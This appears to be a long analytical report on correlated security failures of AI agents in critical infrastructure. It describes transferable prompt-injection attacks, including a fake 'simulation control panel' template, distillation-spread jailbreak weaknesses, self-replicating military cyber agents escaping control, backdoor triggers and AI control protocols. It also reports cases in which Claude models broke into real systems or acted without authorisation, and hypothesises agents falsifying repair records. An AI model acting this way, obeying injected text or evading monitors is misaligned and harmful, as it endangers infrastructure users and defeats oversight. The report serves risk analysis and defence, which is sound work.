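The same average number of failures can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how many happen at once. Electricity companies in trouble can borrow crews, spare parts and power from their neighbours. That works when 10 companies across a continent need help, but probably not when 305 need it in the same week.

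A good safety record is also less evidence of safety when companies share a weakness. If their failures were independent, the industry would see about 10 incidents a year and could learn from them. If the weakness were fully shared, the industry would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without an incident, and it would then have no practice in responding to the first one.

### Attacks that work on several models

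Which case is closest to reality depends partly on whether an attack written for one model works on others. After Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5.

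A company that uses a weak model is exposed to attacks developed on both weak and strong models, while a company that uses a strong model is fairly safe from those developed on weak ones. An attacker who wants many victims therefore has a reason to practise on the strongest model.

Some attacks needed only small edits to work in other scenarios or against other models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. However, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so attacks may look more portable than they are. The sample of 44 is also small, and developers have since released more robust models.

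*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which reports on the earlier contest, found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. One attack template worked on 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours in three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% in two models from other companies.

These tests don't show how many different attacks someone would need to break a whole population of models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number. Its program searches for a text that breaks as many models as possible, removes those models from the pool, and repeats the search on the rest. If two texts are enough to break eight models, the models have much the same weaknesses, but if it takes eight texts, they share few.

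Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained the models on the output of a stronger one, a common technique called distillation. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's output | After more training on Claude Opus 4.6's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
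| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

So a shared teacher made the models easier to break together. In a third pool of ten small models, this collective robustness fell by 15.0%, while the robustness of the individual models fell by only 5.3%. A buyer who tested one model at a time would have missed most of the change. The attacks were jailbreaks by an attacker who could see inside the models, so the figures don't carry over directly to hijacked agents.

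Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than by chance, and warns that counting providers may overstate how much the models differ. In an experiment in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed in the same places. Shared mistakes make shared weaknesses more plausible, but an attacker still has to find a text that exploits such a weakness.

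### How many companies use the same model

The market for models is quite concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is a report on business spending on AI, based on a September survey of almost 400 decision-makers at US companies. It found that Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on connecting their own software to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share was 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. These figures appear in 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article from China's National Business Daily.

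Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, calls itself a partner of Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that show Anthropic ahead. Spending figures also overstate how concentrated use is, because open models are cheap. Open models received 4% of US companies' spending on models but handled 19% of the tokens. None of these figures are specific to electricity companies, which may buy differently.

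Two companies that use the same model can still run very different agents. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for running agents. OpenAI's came first with 33%, followed by Google's with 24%, while Anthropic's had 11%. The gap between that 11% and Anthropic's 55% of spending in the other survey suggests that many customers run its models inside other companies' software, though the two surveys covered different companies.

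Direct measurements of how permissions, prompts and tools differ between operators are hard to find. These differences probably matter a lot to an attacker, who would first have to discover details such as the names of an agent's tools. The most effective tricks in Gray Swan's contest also varied with the type of agent. But agents become more alike when operators keep the default settings, as those in the OpenClaw survey did with isolation.

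A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose the 1,000 electricity companies choose models in proportion to the spending figures, and an attacker sends all of them an email written to beat the leading model. At success rates borrowed from Gray Swan's contest, the email would work at half of the 550 companies with that model and 44% of the other 450, hijacking about 470 agents. If one in ten of those agents has the tool needed for the attack, the attacker can do harm at 47 companies. To reach the middle case of 300 companies, almost two thirds of the hijacked agents would need to have the tool.

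Even 470 is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, as are the contest rates it is based on. An email telling each agent to look for something worth stealing would require less knowledge of the target, but such attacks have been rare so far.

### One vendor and one update

An attacker who gets inside the vendor can avoid most of these obstacles. *SoK* includes model weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels in the AI supply chain, and notes that compromising this chain can expose otherwise unconnected organisations. If a vendor update carries a harmful instruction to every agent, differences between customers' prompts will give little protection.

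The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure of this type, although it was an accident. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows, sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows, yet airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

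The customers had different firewalls, settings and security teams, but this mattered little because their computers all accepted updates from the same source. The fully shared case is therefore fairly realistic for a vendor's customers, even though it is unlikely for an email. The obvious, long-standing remedy is for a vendor to send each update to a few customers first and wait to see what happens.

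### The debate over software monoculture

Security experts were discussing shared weaknesses long before companies had AI agents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the use of Windows on nearly every desktop computer to a farm that grows only one crop. It argued that spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns but not against an attack that reaches them all, because the spares have the same flaws. It proposed that no operating system should have more than 50% of the installed base in any critical industry or in government. The trade association that published it had already sided against Microsoft in its antitrust case, but the argument doesn't depend on the publisher's position.

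In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, identified three flaws in the earlier analysis. Computers with the same operating system are less alike than potatoes of one variety, because they have different firewalls, patches and settings. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Variety also costs money, and one system secured by experts can be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Finally, having two or three systems is little better than having one, and each adds its own vulnerabilities.

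The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to put almost identical software on its desktop computers. A workshop it commissioned concluded that the better choice depends on the type of attack (Fred Schneider, 2008, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*). The last column of the table below extends this distinction to AI agents.

| What the attack exploits | Effect of using the same software everywhere | Example with AI agents |
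|---|---|---|
| A mistake in how someone set up the system | Helps, because experts can prepare one safe setup | An agent with far too much access |
| A flaw in the software itself | Makes things worse, because everyone has the flaw | A message that hijacks a widely used model |
| Misplaced trust between machines | Leaves the problem open, and variety can add weak points | An agent that believes a hijacked one |

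A small electricity company with no security specialists might therefore be safer using the same well-designed agent as everyone else. It would avoid the most common mistakes but be exposed, along with the other users, to any large failure of that agent.

Suppose the 1,000 companies divide equally among three models instead of all using one, and each model has an independent 1% yearly chance of a weakness that exposes all its customers. The average is still 10 compromises a year. The chance that at least one group of about 333 companies is compromised rises to almost 3%, but the chance that all 1,000 are compromised in the same year drops from 1% to one in a million. Variety makes shared failures smaller but more frequent, which is better if society can cope with 333 failures but not with 1,000.

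That calculation assumes that the models' weaknesses are independent. If attacks transfer between models as often as they did in Gray Swan's contest, using three suppliers provides much less protection than calculated.

The Air Force workshop also recommended artificial variety. Windows Vista, for example, arranged its memory differently on each computer, so an attack that relied on a particular layout would often just crash the machine. Operators of AI agents could similarly mark outside text differently at each company. The tests of Spotlighting showed that an attacker who adapts can usually beat such markings, but varying them might still hinder someone who sends the same email to everybody.

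### What AI adds to an old dependence

Companies already depend on a few operating systems and cloud providers, and a stolen administrator password at a cloud provider is dangerous whether or not its customers use AI. But shared models add some problems.

Shared origins are harder to detect in AI models than in operating systems. A buyer can easily tell Windows from Linux, but may be unable to tell that two models from different companies learned from the same teacher model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they process information in similar ways. It adds that a single model can serve healthcare, finance and education at once, so one fault may affect several sectors whose regulators each see only part of the problem.

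A developer that hosts its own model can update it for every customer at once, which is much faster than waiting for thousands of administrators to install a Windows patch. But a patch usually fixes a particular vulnerability permanently, whereas further training has so far only made prompt injection less likely to work.

The local differences that slowed the Storm worm may also help less against attacks on AI agents. A firewall can block a worm's connection, but a malicious email reaches an agent by the same route as its normal work. When an attack compromises one company's agent, another company's main protection is any difference in what its own agent is allowed to do.

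A company can create a monoculture within its own systems. Suppose the electricity company has a second AI agent check the first one's switching plans, and both run on the same model. A text that fools one may well fool the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models rate the work of similar models too favourably, and that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Checking the plans with conventional software avoids this shared weakness.

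### Concentration as the larger problem

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose customers or licences, but they concede that this is little comfort if a company is so powerful that it "might take down civilization with it". Their example is the data loss that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause. They are describing an accident, but someone who hijacked that agent could cause the same loss deliberately.

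*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a much smaller case in which no agent was hijacked. A software engineer wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the manufacturer. The manufacturer's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The flaw was in an ordinary login check, but it exposed thousands of vacuums because they all connected to the manufacturer's central servers.

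Narayanan and Kapoor see such concentration of power as the bigger problem, so they want to spread control among many companies, encourage competition and release open models. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers, partly because many products would then depend on the same model, a danger they compare to the Windows worms of the 2000s. They acknowledge that open models and competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists.

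Their reply supports the ordinary-security view in one respect. If the danger comes from one system controlling every device, then how an attacker gets in matters less than how many devices the system controls, and a badly secured server in that position would be almost as dangerous as an AI agent.

But this doesn't show that existing security practice covers the risk. A security team can restrict its own agent, but breaking up a supplier or making competitors buy something else is a job for competition authorities and industry regulators. The risk therefore meets the test that different people must act, and it meets the test of scale whenever adopting AI leads companies to share something they didn't share before.

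Geer and colleagues proposed a version of this remedy in 2003, but Windows remained dominant on desktops for years afterwards. Spending on AI models is becoming more concentrated, and Anthropic's 55% share would exceed a 50% cap if regulators applied one to spending. Regulators would also need a better measure than market share, because five suppliers provide little variety if the same two attacks work on all their models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method is a start, but it would have to work on real agents, with their tools and permissions.

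Regulators could make more limited rules in the meantime, such as requiring electricity companies that rely on each other for emergency help to use different vendors for any agent that can affect the network. Each company can also keep enough trained staff to run its network without AI, a fallback that doesn't depend on new rules or on how similar the models are.

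## How a security failure could become a catastrophe

An attack that hijacked agents at hundreds of companies in the same week could be very expensive without causing mass death or lasting social breakdown. No cyberattack so far has come close to causing either. Anyone who thinks the hacking of AI systems is a separate route to catastrophe therefore has to explain why attacks on AI built into infrastructure could be so much worse than past attacks.

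### Losses, deaths and recovery

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, put the combined damage from the WannaCry and NotPetya worms at more than $14 billion. Those two attacks and the three later incidents in the table are among the costliest on record, but the damage estimates for them cover different things.

| Incident | Estimated loss | What the estimate covers | Recovery |
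|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | About $4 billion | Victims worldwide | England's health service ended its emergency response after a week |
| NotPetya worm, 2017 | $10 billion | Victims worldwide | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days |
| Ransomware at Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, 2024 | About $3 billion | Costs to its owner, UnitedHealth | Weeks for the main services, months for others |
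| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 (an accident) | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, except Microsoft | About a week for most computers |
| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | The British economy, including suppliers | Production stopped for about five weeks |

Attacks on essential services have usually had brief effects. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In the summer of 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water and sewage utilities in 12 US states, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They changed passwords and left staff temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods.

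Deaths are harder to count, because the victims are usually people who were already ill. In 2020, a woman in Germany died after ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors could not show that the delay had killed her. In London, a hospital trust said that a 2024 cyberattack on a laboratory company had delayed a patient's blood test, and that the delay had contributed to the patient's death.

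Researchers can use statistics to detect deaths that nobody would notice individually. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the full number was probably higher. It would still have to be thousands of times higher to match the death toll of a major natural disaster.

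### The sceptical case

People have predicted a catastrophic cyberattack since the 1990s, but none has happened. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the best-known argument from this record in *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). He thinks no such attack has happened because the states capable of one would gain little and risk retaliation, while the terrorists who might want one lack the skill.

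Tom Johansmeyer, who spent years estimating disaster losses for insurers, argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024) that digital damage is usually easier to reverse than physical damage. Builders have to replace the houses a hurricane destroys one at a time, but most cyberattacks leave the machines intact, and once somebody has written a fix, everyone can copy it.

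Insurers have also modelled far larger losses. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge University imagined an attack that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the northeastern United States without power. They estimated that it would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. In 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three versions that range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

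These figures are estimates of how much output the economy would lose if the scenario happened, and don't account for how likely it is. If the payments attack had a 1-in-200 chance each year, for example, the average loss would be $17.5 billion a year. The sceptics mostly dispute the probability, so they can accept the modelled loss.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of catastrophe. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $3.5 trillion over five years is less than 1% of output in that period. The payments attack would cost far more than the basic version of the blackout, but the blackout would probably kill more people because it would affect heating, water and hospitals.

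Insurers are not fully reassured by the record either. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers may exclude these attacks because they can't estimate or afford the largest losses, even if they think such losses are unlikely.

### Whether the record is a fair guide

Attackers may have done less damage so far than they could have. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a future conflict. Criminals have a different reason to limit the damage, because they want ransoms and couldn't collect them from a ruined country.

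This restraint may last, as it has with nuclear weapons. But it depends on politics, and a war could end it even if the defences were no weaker. Restraint also fails when an attack spreads further than the attackers intended. Western governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but also hit Russia's state oil company.

The record also comes from a period when AI controlled very few physical processes. AI agents mostly work on business networks, like the one at the imaginary electricity company. This keeps the present danger low, but it also makes past incidents weak evidence about a world in which agents run pumps and switches.

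Operators have good reasons to move in that direction. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) considers full automation suitable for tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, because people are too slow. But such a controller need not be a language model. If it isn't one, an attacker might manipulate it with false sensor readings but could not hijack it with instructions in an email.

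Past recoveries also depended on people who could run equipment by hand. In 2015, the Ukrainian engineers drove to substations and closed the switches themselves. If an electricity company has 60 substations and a crew needs two hours to restore each one, 20 trained crews could finish in six hours. If the company has come to rely on automation and has only four crews left, they would need at least 30 hours. Having fewer crews would save the company money every year until the attack, without changing its safety record.

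Rare events are easy to miss in a short record. The Morris worm spread 38 years ago, and there has been no cyber catastrophe since. If the annual risk had been 10%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 2%, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But at a 1% annual risk, the chance would have been 68%. AI agents have been used in infrastructure for only a few years, and even at a 10% annual risk, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 81%.

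Sceptics can reply that smaller incidents are evidence too, because if attacks could cause catastrophe, many more of them should have killed hundreds of people. This is a stronger argument than counting catastrophes, but it depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get more costly. Suppose a $10 billion attack happens about once every 38 years. If attacks ten times as costly are a tenth as frequent, a $1 trillion attack happens about every 3,800 years. If they are a third as frequent, it happens about every 340 years. There have been only one or two attacks of NotPetya's size, too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

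### Five conditions

For a hijacking of integrated AI to end in catastrophe, roughly five things have to be true:

1. A capable attacker wants to cause mass harm.
2. The attacker gains access to enough systems.
3. The AI in those systems has authority over physical processes or functions that keep people alive.
4. Independent safety devices fail to prevent the harm.
5. Society fails to restore essential services within weeks.

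If each condition has a 30% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At 70% each, it is about 17%.

| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of the five probabilities. Two reasonable people who differ moderately about each condition can reach results that differ by a factor of 70, which may explain some of the dispute between the two views. The result also needs a time period. A 0.2% chance per century would worry few people, but a 0.24% chance per year adds up to about 7% over 30 years.

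Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The fourth, for example, is the chance that safety devices fail when a determined attacker already controls AI systems that run physical processes. That chance could be much higher than the rate at which the devices fail by accident, because such an attacker would probably try to disable them.

Multiplying unconditional averages can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are experts, who have a 90% chance of meeting each of three conditions (gaining access, defeating the safety devices and preventing recovery), and the other half are amateurs, who have a 10% chance. The average chance of meeting each condition is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But experts meet all three conditions 73% of the time and amateurs almost never do, so the true chance of an attack succeeding is about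 36%.

Long chains can also make a risk look small if they leave out alternative routes. For example, an attacker might cause mass casualties by releasing a toxic gas near a city, even if recovery efforts succeed. But chains also help defenders, who need to break only one link. If four conditions each stay at 70% and society reduces the fifth to 1%, the chance of catastrophe is again about 0.2%.

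### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar describe such a pathway in much more detail. They consider fully autonomous AI agents that armed forces would build to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Their definition of a catastrophic risk requires "enormous losses" but doesn't require that recovery be doubtful. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, near the bottom of the scale.

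Dubber and Lazar find AI tools that could already complete almost every stage of a cyberattack, from studying the target to doing the damage, with little or no help. In 2025, the tools were weakest at the last stage, in which an agent decides for itself what to do with its access. Their example of this stage is an agent that a state has told to disrupt another country's election. The agent learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it destroys the electronic rolls and their backups the day before the printing.

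They then explain why states would build such agents and aim them at civilian infrastructure. Threatening a rival's electricity, fuel or water is a useful way to coerce it. An agent could also retaliate after an enemy had destroyed or cut off the government that built it, which might appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Competition would encourage states to deploy agents before testing them fully, making it more likely that one escapes control.

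Dubber and Lazar argue that an escaped agent becomes far more dangerous if it copies itself. It could spread whole copies or pieces of its model across many networks, and the surviving pieces could repair the rest. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would limit a model split among distant machines, but regard this as an engineering problem. Guan and colleagues' worm avoids part of the problem by running its model on captured machines.

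Dubber and Lazar address the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised, especially against opponents who try to confuse them. They argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than a physical battlefield, because data arrives in standard, labelled formats, and that even the simple worms of 2017 did great damage. They answer the objection that defenders would notice a large model copying itself by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected in time. They also doubt that a ban would work, since states could not prove what they had without revealing the flaws their weapons exploit, and leaked code spreads easily.

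These replies support the claim that such an agent could spread and persist. The argument that this would lead to catastrophe is much weaker. WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world, but their victims rebuilt their networks. Losing the voter rolls could cause a political crisis, but it would not by itself cause mass death. A country can also restore its water supply without first finding every copy of an agent, if staff can disconnect the pumps from the network and run them by hand.

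Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of fallback, along with paper records and strict separation between networks. They say existing infrastructure often lacks it because of cost, or because operators trust their outer defences. So their pathway depends heavily on the fifth condition, and they offer less evidence for it than for the technical steps.

In their pathway the AI is the attacker, so only some of the steps apply to the argument about aligned systems, in which someone hijacks the AI.

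| When the AI is the attacker | When the AI is the target |
|---|---|
| A state builds an agent to attack infrastructure | The operator supplies the agent, but an attacker still has to want mass harm |
| The agent has to break in | The agent is already inside, with valid permissions |
| The agent decides how to do damage | Carries over, within whatever the agent can do or persuade people to do |
| The agent copies itself to other networks | Mostly does not carry over, though malicious prompts can spread and a shared vendor can expose many agents at once |
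| Nobody can switch the agent off | The owner can, but stored instructions and damage already done may remain |
| Essential services fail and people cannot restore them | Carries over unchanged |

The hijacker therefore has an easier start than the military agent but less time to act. This pathway to catastrophe is most plausible if the hijacked agent completes the harm before anyone switches it off, for example by destroying equipment.

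### Tests on industrial systems

Real attackers have begun to use AI against industrial targets. In January 2026, intruders at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, relied heavily on AI tools, according to a report by the security firm Dragos, described in SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. In August, US agencies warned about attacks on Siemens industrial controllers, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*.

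Laboratory tests suggest that AI's ability to do this improved quickly during 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* introduces a range that involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack. AISI cautioned that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result was weak evidence of its industrial skills. In May, a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

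Work on real controllers was harder. Researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to a similar controller, Cybersecurity Dive reported in September. The work took eight hours, and a person had to steer Claude away from dead ends. When Claude tried to improve the attack, it disabled the controller. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer the strongest models available.

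*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by October, AI agents had achieved every objective in eight industrial scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen. In one case, they got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment.

The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan an attack, but not carry it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, but three others that the researchers also ranked at the frontier succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36%. A sound plan may still fail in a real plant because equipment can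 react badly to unexpected commands, but that reaction may disrupt the service even if the attack fails.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a company network with no industrial equipment but much better defences. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

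These results make the second condition, access, considerably more plausible. They provide much less evidence about mass harm, because no test involved an entire region's infrastructure or measured how long operators would need to recover. The *SoK* survey has a similar gap. It describes the evidence on how failures spread from one system to another as comparatively sparse, with only 23 of its 226 sources bearing on that subject and 157 on new attack and defence capabilities.

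The tests may weaken the case for treating hijacked AI as a separate route to catastrophe. If an attacker's own agent can reach the controls in 16 minutes, the attacker does not need to hijack the electricity company's agent. A company that removed all its AI would still face that attacker. Hijacking remains useful to an attacker where the company has separated its networks well but has given its own agent access across them.

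The US Department of Energy has a testbed called Mjölnir for studying the AI that energy companies would use. It shows how a model behaves under attack, including whether it acts unsafely or reveals sensitive data, and lets utilities compare models. Its results should be more relevant to the argument about aligned AI than tests in which AI is the attacker.

### Safety devices and recovery

Many plants have safety devices that do not depend on the main control system. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a transformer when the current is dangerously high, whatever an AI agent recommends. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report on using such non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment.

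Attackers have tried to get past devices of this kind. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led investigators to the malware. The attack failed, but it showed that a safety system on the network is not fully independent.

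An agent could also weaken the devices by giving unsafe advice. In the grid scenario in *SoK*, the assistant's unsafe recommendation may lead to changes in the protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring systems. A relay is independent of the agent only if the staff who adjust it don't rely on the agent's data.

If the safety devices fail, recovery time depends largely on whether the attacker has damaged equipment or only software. Staff can reinstall software in days or weeks, but a new large power transformer often takes more than a year to arrive. The Texas blackouts of February 2021 give some idea of the possible harm, although hacking didn't cause them. Millions of people lost power for up to several days in freezing weather, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. The grid's operator said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse that could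 have lasted weeks or months.

AI can help defenders recover. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the network. In one scenario, a small model running on the organisation's own machines detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a frontier model took about two hours. An operator could use a small model like that in an emergency without relying on an outside provider.

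Using AI for recovery can also give it new authority. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that responds to intrusions in industrial networks. It learned from 14 days of network traffic, and it uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live process. An attacker who manipulated those counts might be able to make the agent reboot a healthy process or leave a compromised one running.

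Sharma and Pursiainen would require a person to approve restoring service, and would have people set the goals and limits in a major crisis. They argue that AI handles variation it has learned from past data but struggles with crises unlike anything in that data. An attacker can create such a crisis on purpose. People also make worse decisions under stress and with too much information, so Sharma and Pursiainen want operators to train in simulations and exercises. Human approval would offer little protection if the person giving it had never restored the network without AI.

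### The least supported premise

The argument that an aligned AI can still be dangerous assumes that the AI holds authority whose abuse would cause irrecoverable harm, and that an attacker can direct that authority. The second assumption is much better supported. Testers hijacked every model in a large public contest, and attackers can also steal an agent's keys. It is uncertain how often these attacks would work on a carefully guarded agent, but few people who study the problem think the chance is negligible.

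The first premise has the least support. It requires the third, fourth and fifth conditions to hold together, and there is little evidence for any of them. The agencies that report AI agents in critical infrastructure do not describe any whose misuse would do damage a country could not reverse. This is weak evidence of safety, because little public information exists about what these agents are allowed to do. Still, the distinct-pathway view requires at least one realistic example of an agent with that much authority. The military pathway does not provide one, because its agents have to seize their power from outside.

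The premise is more plausible if it refers to many agents together. Each electricity company may give its agent too little authority to cause a catastrophe, but a thousand companies' agents might have enough between them if one attack works on most of the agents and the companies all depend on the same few repair crews and spare transformers. Each company could then check its own agent, correctly conclude that the worst outcome was a local blackout, and miss the danger of many agents being hacked at once.

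## What follows for security engineering and alignment research

A developer with 100 spare engineers, or a government with £10 million to give away, has to decide whether to use them to keep attackers away from AI systems or to make the systems' own goals more reliable. The two kinds of work prevent different failures, although they overlap a good deal.

### Four combinations

An AI system can be aligned or misaligned, and it can be secure or insecure. At the electricity company, the four combinations might look like this:

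| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The agent schedules repairs well, apart from honest mistakes | The agent means well, but a forged email can deceive it and a thief can use its keys |
| Misaligned | The agent postpones difficult repairs to make its record look better, but fixed limits contain the harm | The agent falsifies its record, and an outsider can direct it as well |

Alignment research cannot make up for poor security. Someone can steal an agent's keys or tamper with a vendor's update even if the agent is well aligned. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can retrain the copy until it no longer refuses anything.

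Security engineering cannot make up for misalignment either, because an agent whose goal is to look productive will keep postponing difficult repairs within whatever limits the company sets. But some security measures can help with an untrustworthy agent.

| Measure | When an outsider hijacks an aligned agent | When the agent is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Better protection for the agent's keys | Prevents theft | Does nothing, because the agent is supposed to have the keys |
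| Training to ignore commands in emails | Makes deception harder | Does nothing about the agent's own goals |
| Training against harmful shortcuts | Helps if the agent can see that an action is harmful | Addresses the cause |
| Fixed limits on payments and switching plans | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, unless the agent finds a way around them |
| Monitoring by separate software | May catch the attack | May catch the behaviour, unless the agent learns to hide it |

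Several incidents in 2026 involved failures of both security and alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on the company's operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

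Either security engineering or alignment research could have prevented these break-ins. The right network settings would have kept the models in the simulation, and a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real target would have done little damage even with the wrong settings. In a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so preventing the incident would have required a better-behaved model or tighter limits on what it could do online.

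### Work that serves both

Training a model to resist injected instructions is the most obvious project for security engineers and alignment researchers to share. It makes hijacking harder and teaches the model whose wishes to serve, which is part of alignment. But the overlap is only partial, because an agent could ignore every command from a supplier and still falsify its own repair record.

Designs that stop outside text from triggering actions also leave a misaligned model with fewer decisions to make. The electricity company might adopt such a design to guard against forged emails and, without doing anything more, get some protection against the agent itself.

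The field of AI control goes further and treats the model as a possible attacker. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to programming problems and try to hide flaws in them. They then tested ways to catch or remove the flaws by combining GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, with human checks on a small number of solutions. This work applies security engineering methods to an alignment problem, and it gives measurable results without requiring anyone to know the model's goals. However, it depends on a weaker model and a few people being able to oversee a stronger model.

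Security also protects alignment research from sabotage. Someone who can change a model's training data may be able to plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase. The model would then seem aligned in every test the developer ran, but the attacker could use the phrase to make it misbehave.

### The case for security first

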